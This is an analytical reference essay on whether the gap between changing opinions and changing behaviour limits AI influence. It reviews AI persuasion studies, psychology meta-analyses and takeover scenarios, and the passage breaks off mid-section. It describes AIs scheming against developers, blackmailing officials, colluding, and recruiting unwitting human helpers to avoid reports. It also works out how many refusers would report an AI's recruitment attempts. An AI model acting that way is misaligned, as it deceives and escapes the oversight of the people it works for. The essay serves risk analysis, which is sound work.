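# The Gap Between Changing Minds and Changing Behavior as a Limit on AI Influence

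## Attitudes, intentions, actions, and the argument about AI

The attitude–behavior gap is the difference between what people say they favor or intend and what they do. Psychologists have studied it since Richard LaPiere's work on hotel and restaurant owners in the 1930s. Environmental researchers also know it well, since many shoppers say they favor ethical goods but few buy them. The gap is now part of a debate about artificial intelligence. If conversation changes opinions more easily than it changes votes, spending or people's willingness to take risks, even a very persuasive AI might gain little power over events.

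*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which British adults, recruited online, each chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the chat, and could then sign it with their name and email address. In the first round, with 8,000 people, some of the models were instructed to argue from facts about the issue. Those conversations raised stated support by 0.20 standardized units (explained below), against 0.07 for conversations that followed other instructions. But they did not produce more signatures, raising the signing rate by 12 percentage points, against 13 for the others.

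Both kinds of conversation did raise signing, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. That complicates the argument about AI a good deal.

### Terms

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, and researchers usually measure it with a survey. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that giving blood is a good thing. An intention is what a person says they will do, such as when she says she will give blood on Thursday. Behavior is what the person does, which here means whether she gives blood that day.

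Persuasion means getting someone to believe or favor something by argument, information or appeal. A friend who convinces a skeptic that hospitals run short of blood has persuaded him. Mobilization means getting someone who already agrees to act. The friend can do this without any argument, by giving the person the clinic's address and offering a lift. Compliance means doing what another party wants for any reason, with or without a change of mind. An employee who gives blood because the company offers a free afternoon has complied, even if he still thinks donating is pointless. Obedience is compliance with someone the person sees as having the right to give orders, as when a recruit joins the donation line because the sergeant told him to.

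Behavioral cost is everything that makes an act hard, including money, effort, time, risk, shame and legal danger. Leverage is the power an AI gains over events through what people do for it or allow it to do. An act's behavioral cost doesn't always match the leverage it gives. For example, typing a password into a chat window takes almost no effort but may give an AI a great deal of leverage.

The phrase "attitude–behavior gap" covers two different findings. The first is about levels, and an example is that far more people approve of giving blood than give it. The second is about effects, and an example is that a leaflet may raise approval without leading anyone to donate. The argument that the gap limits AI influence depends on the second finding, which does not follow from the first. A large group of people who approve but have not yet acted is an opportunity for anyone trying to mobilize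 them.

### Percentage points and standardized effects

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 30 in 100 people sign a petition after a neutral chat and 42 in 100 sign after a persuasive one, the effect is 12 percentage points, or a 40 percent increase in signing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than a 200-word message from the same model. The message alone moved them about 7 points, so the conversation's effect was 41 percent larger.

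One point can stand for quite different things. For a petition, it is one more signer in every hundred people. For an opinion rated from 0 to 100, it is one step in the average rating. For a £1 bonus that participants may give to charity, it is one penny per person.

A standardized effect puts different outcomes on a common scale by dividing the average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 moves the average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. In their second round, with 9,950 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations raised support for the petition by 0.15 standardized units and signing by 19.7 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 50 percentage points, so the rise in signing is at least 0.39 standardized units. The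 comparison is rough because a seven-point rating scale and a signature are very different measures, but it gives no sign that signing rose less than support.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting little leverage runs as follows.

1. An AI without a body gains leverage over events through what people do.
2. The evidence for AI's influence over people mostly measures what they say.
3. Saying carries over weakly into doing.
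4. So an AI's leverage is smaller than persuasion studies suggest.

*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) takes up the question of how a "disembodied intelligence trapped in a computer" could kill anyone. The first premise gives one answer, which is that it could get people to do things. This premise is only partly true, because an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools such as email, payments or code, can move money or copy files without persuading anyone. Such an agent still depends on the people who gave it the tools and have not taken them away, which is why the definition of leverage includes what people allow. Where people already allow an agent to act, the gap between opinion and action does little to limit what it can do.

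The second premise was true of nearly all the research until recently. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. That is durable for a single chat, but the effect was on answers to survey questions. As late as 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues described the existing work as overwhelmingly about attitudes. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of conversational AI avatars and environmental behavior, reviews the field and similarly cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behavior are not interchangeable.

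Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which has two readings. The first is that results about opinion are a poor guide to results about action. The petition experiments support this. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first round, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second round, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero. These data rule out a tight link, but they could have missed a weaker one, because both samples are small and the second-round strategies differed little in their effects on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points.

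On the other reading, effects on action are smaller than effects on opinion. The conclusion depends on this reading, but a lack of correlation does not establish it. If attitude studies are a poor guide to behavior, they may overstate or understate an AI's influence on what people do. Only studies that measure the act can show which, and the answer probably depends on how much the act demands of a person.

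### Who expects social manipulation to bring power, and who doubts it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and encourage courses of action it wants. Several of the other powers do not depend on changing anyone's opinions, so an AI that was poor at persuasion could still hack or make money. Bostrom also calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, a far higher bar than outperforming a professional fundraiser.

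Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made a starker claim in 2002: an AI confined to a text channel could talk its keeper into releasing it, because "Humans are not secure." He tested this in two online conversations, playing the AI while a volunteer played the keeper. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the rules he drew up afterwards forbid the AI player to offer real payment or make real threats. The trials therefore cover only talk, not other ways of getting people to comply. Releasing the AI is also easy to do, though its consequences would be enormous. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* only briefly recaps the argument that a superintelligent AI could manipulate humans and create overpowering technologies, which it treats as a case others have already made.

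The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the most direct doubts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because chance and other unavoidable error limit how well anyone can do the task, and skilled humans already work close to that limit. They also object to the usual tests. In one evaluation of AI models for dangerous abilities, some participants only reported whether they believed a claim, and others risked no more than a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests may not show whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous task.

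Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, among others, and offered cash prizes to the best human persuaders. On political opinions rated from 0 to 100, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

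That result undercuts any general claim that humans are near the ceiling of persuasion, at least in text. It does less to undercut the prediction itself, which concerns acts against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor also left the prediction somewhat imprecise, because they were unsure how much to allow for human limits such as impatience. An AI that is more persuasive because it writes more and faster may be exploiting such a limit, though the reason makes little difference to the person being persuaded.

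Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed *Superintelligence*, questions an earlier assumption in the argument, that much greater intelligence must bring correspondingly greater power. Bostrom compares the relation between a supercomputer and humanity to that between a man and a mouse. Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have much larger brains than mice but have not taken over the world. This doubt would remain even if people always acted on their stated intentions.

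### Two ways the argument could fail

An AI may change behavior directly, without first changing opinions. The weak link between what people say and what they do would not limit that kind of influence. The petition results offer some support for this possibility. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the gains in stated support came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The second effect is mobilization, which studies that measure only attitudes will tend to miss.

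AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last of their experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues worked with a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with one of the firm's canvassers or with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

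When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. This fading matters more to a cause that needs people to keep giving than to one that needed a single transfer and already has the money. The setting is a more serious limitation. Participants had signed up for paid studies, sat through a conversation they might have closed at home, and could lose at most a pound. An effect of this size on such a low-stakes decision cannot show how the same people would respond to a request to break the law or quit a job.

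An AI may also get people to comply without changing their minds. A courier delivers a parcel without holding a view on what is inside, and a clerk processes a form because a manager asked. Neither has an attitude that a survey could usefully track, so the gap between attitudes and behavior does not limit what they do. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website, which the outlet suspects is a joke, where AI agents can hire people for physical errands. Wages work the same way whoever pays them, and orders and false pretenses do not need agreement either. Yudkowsky's rules for the keeper and the AI exclude payment, and the persuasion experiments offer participants reasons rather than wages for the act itself, so neither measures this kind of compliance. How much an AI could get this way depends on the act. The acts it might need range from not interfering to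 a lasting commitment at serious risk, and they can be divided into six levels of difficulty.

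## A graded scale of what an AI might need people to do

The compliance scale sorts the things an AI might need from people by how hard it usually is to get someone to do them. The levels and their order are original to this reference and are based on judgment, not measurements.

| Level | Two examples | Usual cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaction | A manager leaves an AI system running after an odd result; a regulator lets a review deadline pass | Almost none |
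| 2. Cheap act | An administrator approves an AI's request for access; a shopper signs a petition | Seconds or minutes |
| 3. Ordinary paid work | A crew moves furniture; a technician installs servers | Time and effort, which wages repay |
| 4. Consequential personal choice | A nurse leaves a secure job for a start-up; a legislator backs an unpopular bill | Income, reputation or career |
| 5. Knowing breach of a rule or law | An employee copies a confidential file for an outsider; an inspector signs a false certificate | Risk of dismissal, prosecution and shame |
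| 6. Lasting commitment at serious risk | A volunteer goes to fight in a war; a member of a banned group spends years in hiding | Risk of prison, injury or death |

The levels are only roughly in order of difficulty. Speeding is a knowing breach of the law, for example, but most drivers find it easier than leaving a job. The order also does not match leverage, since one approval at level 2 may give an AI more leverage than a volunteer soldier could.

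### Other ways of classifying human help

Researchers who write about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, have mostly classified the AI rather than the people who might help it. The threat models summarized in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mainly concern whether an AI would seek power, whether ordinary training would produce such an AI, and which abilities, such as deception and long-term planning, would help it evade control.

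*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) groups the people an AI might persuade by where they work, with five settings that include AI companies' safety research and military decision support, and by whether they develop, contain, oversee or govern AI. When eight researchers ranked five of the paper's scenarios by risk, nearly every scenario received every rank, largely because the researchers disagreed about how well AI persuasion works in each context.

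The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups people by motive instead. Some might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they think less human control would be good. Others might become attached to an AI and want to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. How common such people are, and whether they could succeed, remains very uncertain.

A third distinction, from criminal law, is whether a person knows he is helping with a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people online for tasks that form part of a crime. A hired person's liability probably depends on what he knew, because the law treats someone who unwittingly carries out another's crime as an "innocent agent". Knowing also changes how much the act demands of him. A courier who carries stolen documents without knowing it is doing ordinary paid work at level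 3, but the same delivery is at level 5 if he knows.

### The six levels

Doing nothing is easy at the time. Stepping in is often harder, because someone has to notice the problem, take responsibility for a shutdown and perhaps explain the losses to a boss. People who do nothing rarely know that they are helping the AI. But the inaction has to last, because one intervention may undo whatever the AI has gained. Several people may also have to hold back at once. If any of five managers can switch a system off, all five must leave it running.

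Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not in itself permanently disempower anyone. People may still hold the right to decide, have a replacement for the system, and run institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone arguing that inaction leads to catastrophe has to explain how people lose all of these.

The value of an act that takes seconds depends almost entirely on who does it. A petition needs thousands of signatures because no signer has special access, whereas one administrator can approve access to a company's accounts. Even an administrator who reads the whole request and knows what the approval does may not know what the AI will do with it, and so can help unknowingly. Usage records could show how often people approve such requests without reading them.

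Paid work takes more time, but the wage compensates for it, and the worker need not know the employer's aims. It can involve thousands of people, most of whom need no special access and are easy to replace, and it lasts as long as the money does. *EpochX* (2026), a paper on how AI agents and people can share tasks, gives the example of a household move in which agents plan and people pack, carry and clean. An AI agent can hire people only if it has money to spend.

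A consequential personal choice is lawful, so a person who turns down the request has no crime to report. It is also the first level at which a person gives up something important without immediate repayment. People tend to take time over such decisions and discuss them with a spouse or friend, which gives doubts time to surface. The number of people an AI would need ranges widely, since three legislators may decide a bill, while changing an industry's workforce takes thousands of people leaving their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts against self-interest applies from this level up. It matters little for the first three levels, where the person gives up almost nothing or gets paid.

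Level 5 often requires only one person with the right access. That person may have to keep the breach secret for years, even if it took only a few minutes. They must know that the act breaks a rule but may be wrong about its purpose. For example, an employee who copies a confidential file may wrongly believe that it will go to a journalist. That belief may ease his conscience, but it does not protect him from dismissal, and he can still refuse or tell his manager.

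A lasting commitment at serious risk is different because the person has to keep renewing it. A volunteer who enlists out of enthusiasm may want to go home months later. Krook describes a man with a mental illness who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill the British queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But the man was already intent on the plan, so the case is at most evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a commitment, which is closer to mobilization than to persuasion. It is also a single case, and many people would end the conversation if a chatbot said the same things to them.

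### The cost of knowing accomplices

Suppose an AI needs ten people who understand what they are helping with, and 1 percent of the people it asks will agree. It would have to ask about 1,000 people, and about 990 would refuse. If 2 percent of those who refuse report the request, there would be about 20 reports. Both percentages are made up for illustration.

If *k* is the number of accomplices, *p* the share of people who consent and *r* the share of refusers who report, the expected number of reports is *k* × *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. With the figures above, that is about two reports per accomplice. The first report would come after about 50 approaches on average, when the expected number of accomplices is only one half. The chance of finding even one accomplice before the first report is about one in three, and the chance of finding all ten is about 1 in 55,000.

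| Share who consent | Share of refusers who report | Approaches needed for ten accomplices | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on both rates, and real rates would vary from person to person. The calculation assumes that the people approached are chosen at random, but someone who already believes that humans should hand over control, or who feels devoted to a particular AI, is far more likely to agree than the average person. Such people might even volunteer, in which case nobody refuses or reports. It therefore matters a great deal how common these motives are, and that is uncertain.

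The calculation also assumes that someone acts on a report. An employer may ignore one complaint about a strange message, but twenty about the same request are harder to ignore if somebody sees them together. The calculation also leaves out accomplices who change their minds, which makes exposure more likely. If each of ten accomplices has a 5 percent chance of going to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. Help at level 6 is vulnerable to this because it lasts so long.

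The calculation counts people who refuse a request they recognize as wrong, and it changes when helpers don't know what they are helping with. Someone who turns down an ordinary delivery job has nothing to report, so the reporting rate falls to about zero. The consent rate becomes the share of people who take such jobs at the going price. If half do, recruiting ten helpers takes about 20 approaches and produces almost no reports.

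Using people who don't know what they are helping with works only for acts that look innocent. A person can carry a parcel without knowing what is in it, but anyone who fires on a crowd knows what they are doing. It is also harder to keep people unaware during a long project, because workers talk to one another and payments leave records. One informed employee may be able to do what an AI needs, but dividing the same job among many uninformed people gives each of them, and their employers, a chance to notice something odd.

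### Takeover scenarios by the help they assume

In several published scenarios of AI takeover, the AI needs no knowing accomplices. *AI 2027*, a fictional account by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed. In the autumn of 2027, safety researchers at an invented company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which advises senior officials, who "almost always accept its recommendations". In 2028, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to special economic zones for very high pay and build factories under Agent-5's detailed instructions. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. The story ends in 2030 with the death of almost everyone.

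The votes and approvals in this story take little effort, and the construction is ordinary paid work. Most members of the public contribute only by not acting. Blackmail of an official comes up once, as something Agent-5 might do when it was sure it wouldn't be caught. The ten committee members matter most. In the scenario's alternative ending, two of them vote differently, the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and the company finds the evidence it needs to shut Agent-4 down. The attitude–behavior gap offers little protection here because approving such systems is the committee's job, so a member who believes that Agent-4 is probably safe can act on that belief by voting.

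A sequence of steps can be unlikely even if each step is easy for the people who take it. Yudkowsky and Soares caution in *Resources for Part II*, a companion page to their book, that their extinction story "isn't a prediction" and that each choice in it may seem plausible in isolation. If five independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only 33 percent.

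*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with no abrupt takeover, which puts it almost entirely at level 1. It argues that as AI replaces human labor and thinking in the economy, culture and government, it can weaken the controls that people exercise through voting and consumer choice. Nobody has to do anything unusual, but a whole society has to remain inactive for a long time, and every election is a chance to change course as long as elections still have an effect. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between delegation and a permanent loss of the means to reverse it separates this scenario from a future in which people simply use a lot of AI.

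Holden Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes requires more from people. In it, AIs no more capable than humans could defeat humanity by coming to rival its total population and resources. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, points out that the work usually imagined for hundreds of millions of these AIs, such as research, coding and trading, is desk work. Turning a design into a product also takes other kinds of work. The scenario also relies on physical sites that the AIs can protect, and people might have to build and supply them. Their help would be ordinary paid work unless they knew what the sites were for, in which case it would belong at level 5 or 6, where the calculation about refusals and reports applies.

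The website TakeOverBench presents two takeover narratives that differ mainly in the human help the AIs need. In *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an AI uses communication and long-term planning to steer what people do, and could need help at almost any level of the scale. In *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, AIs that already hold important roles act together, and the most important human help comes before the plot begins, when people give them those roles. The site presents both only as possibilities, so they don't indicate which kind of help is more likely.

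### Automation as a substitute for human cooperation

The scale so far assumes that a given act must come from a person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar challenge this in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power have historically needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and a coup can fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take power without their cooperation.

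Automation is a serious objection to any argument that rests on the difficulty of levels 5 and 6. A general who needs 10,000 soldiers to fire on protesters needs 10,000 people to do something terrible, and some will refuse. If AI controls the weapons, the general no longer needs the soldiers. Putting those weapons in place still took help from legislators who approved the budget, engineers who installed the software and officers who signed off the tests. Those acts belong mostly at levels 2 and 3, and the people who did them may have had good reasons at the time. Automation therefore reduces the number of helpers and moves their help to an earlier date, when it is easier to get and the helpers are less likely to know what it will be used for.

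The same thing can happen with access. *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that AI models in government agencies and their contractors can have authorized access to classified information and secure networks. An outsider who wanted that information would have to find an employee willing to break the law. An AI already in use there could reach it because someone approved its deployment, so one act at level 2 replaces one at level 5.

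Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with people who want power for themselves. A commenter on their post argues that such a person would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over, because he would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to check it. On this view, an AI might need only one ambitious person, who would knowingly seek power for himself without realizing what he was doing for the AI. The AI Futures Project tells a story of this kind in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Its staff put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming no AI takes over first. These estimates are guesses based on little evidence.

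Automation still needs people to install it. Replacing an army takes years of budgets, contracts and trials, much of it in public, and people can refuse at each stage. Refusing is easier then, because an official who votes against a contract risks an argument with colleagues rather than execution. But people may also find it harder to see why they should refuse. How well this earlier chance to refuse replaces the later one depends mostly on whether people understand what they are giving up.

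Physical work also takes time to automate. In the *EpochX* example, people did the packing and carrying because those tasks were still difficult for machines. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may keep a part in some activities even when AI is highly capable, because they may contribute abilities or perspectives that AI lacks, or because taking part is valuable for human agency or learning. Only the first reason would constrain an AI seeking power. A school may want children to write their own essays even though a machine writes better ones, but an AI that did not value human agency or learning would lose nothing by leaving people out of such activities.

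How long such an AI would need human labor therefore depends on how soon machines can replace it. In *AI 2027*, this takes a year or two. Well-paid workers build the first factories in 2028, and by late 2029 people contribute little beyond a few niche trades, such as collecting old equipment for scrap. But the scenario also puts the last plausible chance for humans to keep control in December 2027, before most of that construction begins. The workers in 2028 could still stop the factories by refusing to work. The claim that humans have already lost control by then assumes that the workers don't know they have a reason to refuse, and that the officials who might have told them still trust Agent-5.

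## Surveys and meta-analyses: how well attitudes predict actions

In a 1934 article, the sociologist Richard LaPiere described two years of driving around the United States with a Chinese couple. Anti-Chinese feeling was strong, and federal law still barred most Chinese immigrants. The three stopped at 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said no.

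The study became the standard example of the attitude–behavior gap, but it measures the gap poorly. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk or waiter who served the couple, and nearly half the establishments never replied. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people traveling with a white American, and LaPiere thought their neat clothes and smiles had a lot to do with the welcome. The visits probably did not influence the replies, since LaPiere got similar answers from places the couple had not visited.

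Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers commonly misread LaPiere's study. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the mismatch he found was between attitudes and the questionnaires that were supposed to measure them. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

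The argument about AI depends on the assumption that people do less than they say they will, but the hotels and restaurants did something they said in writing they would refuse to do. Turning a couple away at the desk is more awkward than writing "no" on a form. Answers to a survey about whether people would help an AI with something questionable could be misleading in the same way.

### Wicker's review and the replies to it

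In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that compared people's attitudes with their actions. The correlations were rarely above 0.30, according to *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?*, an article by the user-research firm MeasuringU. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, a textbook chapter by Frymier and Nadler (2017), reports that Wicker's review caused a "fracas" among scholars.

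Suppose half of all people approve of recycling and half of all people recycle. If the correlation between approving and recycling is 0.30, then 65 percent of those who approve also recycle, compared with 35 percent of everyone else. That is a substantial difference, but about a third of those who approve still don't recycle.

The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen replied that general attitudes are bad at predicting specific acts, and that many studies had asked about one thing and observed another. Ajzen proposed that the two measures should match in target, action, context and time, a rule that *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* still recommends. For example, *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* notes that people's attitudes toward doctors or health policy will not predict whether they get a flu shot. To predict that, a researcher should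 ask them whether getting a flu shot this month would be good or bad. LaPiere's letter did not follow this rule, because it asked about a whole group of people and the staff had dealt with two of them.

Opinions about AI raise the same problem. Someone may strongly oppose giving AI systems more power and still think that approving one access request is a sensible way to clear an inbox. Widespread distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that people would refuse a particular request from an AI.

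### Average correlations

Later researchers tried to settle the dispute with meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.38. In the recycling example, that would be 69 percent against 31. Attitudes predicted behavior better when people were certain of them, held them steadily over time or had direct experience of the matter. The correlation was also higher when the attitude and behavior measures were equally specific, as Fishbein and Ajzen would expect. Kraus also found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reported behavior, so some of the apparent link may come from people describing themselves consistently.

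*Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, another meta-analysis, found that attitudes correlated 0.57 with intentions to save energy, 0.31 with self-reported saving, and 0.34 with actual behavior. The estimate for actual behavior was no lower than the one for self-reports, but its margin of error, from −0.10 to 0.67, was too wide to rule out a weaker link.

Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found a higher average correlation between attitudes and behavior, 0.52, across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They included only studies in which people formed an attitude toward something new to them, so that old habits and opinions would not affect the results. Most of the participants were college students in laboratories. The topic was puzzles in 31 percent of the conditions and a proposal for comprehensive exams at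 the students' university in 46 percent. In 44 percent, the researchers measured behavior immediately after the attitude, and they never waited longer than about two weeks. These conditions resemble a chatbot conversation that ends with a chance to act immediately, but they are a poor guide to what people will do months later about an issue they have argued over for years.

Correlations also vary widely around the average. In one study of the exam proposal, the correlation was 0.64 among students who felt the exams would affect them a great deal, but 0.24 and 0.17 in the two groups with less at stake. Each group had only 27 to 39 students. Attitudes also predicted behavior better when people had heard only one side of an issue. Most people hear the other side before they make an important decision, but someone who gets nearly all their information from one AI system might not.

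The most useful figures for everyday behavior come from prospective studies, which measure attitudes first and behavior later. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled six meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.30 across 426 such studies. Wicker thought correlations rarely exceeded 0.30, so his estimate was fairly accurate, though his critics were right that attitudes matter.

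### The theory of planned behavior

Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, which grew out of his work with Fishbein, is the best-known account of how an attitude leads to an act. Its steps are easiest to follow in the example of the woman thinking of giving blood.

1. She has beliefs about what donating would lead to, what other people think of it and how hard it would be.
2. From these she forms an attitude toward donating, a sense of the social pressure to donate (the "subjective norm") and a sense of how easy it would be for her ("perceived behavioral control").
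3. Together, these three produce an intention, such as to donate on Thursday.
4. The intention leads her to donate, provided that she really can. If the clinic closes early, she does not.

*The utility of the integrated behavior change model as an extension* explains that, in the theory, attitudes and norms affect behavior through intentions. Conner and Norman's averages allow a rough check. Attitudes correlate 0.51 with intentions, and intentions correlate 0.42 with behavior. If attitudes worked only through intentions, the correlation between attitudes and behavior would be the product of these two, about 0.21. It is actually 0.30, so some of the link bypasses the intentions people report.

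The multiplication also shows why a persuader's influence shrinks at each imperfect link in the chain. The last link, from intention to behavior, weakens further with time. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated 0.60 with behavior among people whose intentions stayed stable and only 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted.

Perceived control is the part of the theory that concerns how hard a behavior is. In the National Cancer Institute's example, people may strongly intend to stick to a diet but be less able to do it. On average, adding perceived control to the theory explains only about 2 percent more of the differences in behavior. Difficulty could still matter more than this figure suggests, because people may misjudge it. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behavior less well as goals get harder and among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps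 because they have less time and money to act on their intentions.

An AI trying to get someone to act could work on any of the three influences in the second step. It could argue that the act is good, point out that colleagues have already done it, or fill in the form so that only a signature is missing. Studies of persuasion mostly cover the first of these.

### Experiments that change intentions and then measure behavior

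A variable can predict behavior well and still be a poor way of changing it, as Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (2016). The psychologist Leon Festinger had already raised the problem in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (1964). He looked for studies that had changed people's opinions and then checked how those people behaved, and could find only three.

In one study, researchers interviewed mothers of babies and gave half of them a pamphlet that argued for starting toilet training at 24 months. Right after reading it, the mothers who went on to start training within the year favored starting 2.3 months later than they had before. Six months afterward, they still favored starting 1.6 months later. But they started only 1.2 months later than they had first said they would, while the mothers who never saw the pamphlet started 2.0 months later than they had first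 said. The pamphlet changed opinions for months, with no sign that it delayed training. The comparison covers only 34 mothers in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group and strengthened the treated group's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person would be at the 75th percentile of the comparison group on intention, but only the 64th on behavior.

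Conner and Norman describe four similar meta-analyses, which the table sets beside Webb and Sheeran's. The effects are in standardized units.

| What the treatments changed | Behavior studied | Effect on attitude or intention | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions (Webb and Sheeran) | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions | Exercise and diet | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Intentions | Exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
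| Attitudes | Health | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Feelings about exercise | Exercise | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Behavior changed less than attitudes or intentions in every row, which supports the claim that effects on action are smaller. The gap varies widely, with behavior changing a third as much as intentions in the third row and almost nine-tenths as much as feelings in the last.

The way researchers chose the studies probably exaggerates the shortfall. Most of these meta-analyses included only experiments with a statistically significant effect on attitudes or intentions, which favored experiments that overestimated that effect by chance. Two meta-analyses of persuasive messages found a smaller gap between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior. One covered 702 studies of messages matched to what motivates the recipient and found effects, measured as correlations, of 0.21 on attitudes, 0.19 on intentions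 and 0.18 on observed behavior. The other covered 317 studies and also found effects of similar size on all three. An AI that talks to people one at a time is well placed to match its messages to them.

Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that did not significantly strengthen intentions. Behavior still rose by 0.20 units, so more than half of the 0.36 might have appeared without any notable change in what people said they would do. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that a survey of intentions would miss a good part of what such programs achieve.

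Across the experiments Webb and Sheeran compared, those with larger effects on intentions also tended to have larger effects on behavior (r = 0.57). In the petition experiments, by contrast, gains in support did not predict gains in signatures. The results may differ because Webb and Sheeran compared very different programs, from leaflets to cash incentives, while the petition experiments compared one short chat with another. Intentions and actions may rise together when one program is much stronger than another, even if changes in intention are little help in predicting which of several similar conversations will work best.

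### Behavioral cost as an explanation of the gap

The psychologist Florian Kaiser takes the view that much of the gap is not an inconsistency at all. People with a weak attitude do only the easy things that express it, and people with a strong attitude do the hard things too. In his model, the probability *p* that someone performs an act is

*p* = exp(*a* − *c*) / (1 + exp(*a* − *c*))

where *a* is the strength of the person's attitude, *c* is the cost of the act on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. When the attitude exactly equals the cost, the probability is 50 percent.

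Suppose a persuader raises someone's attitude from 0 to 0.5. The effect depends on the act.

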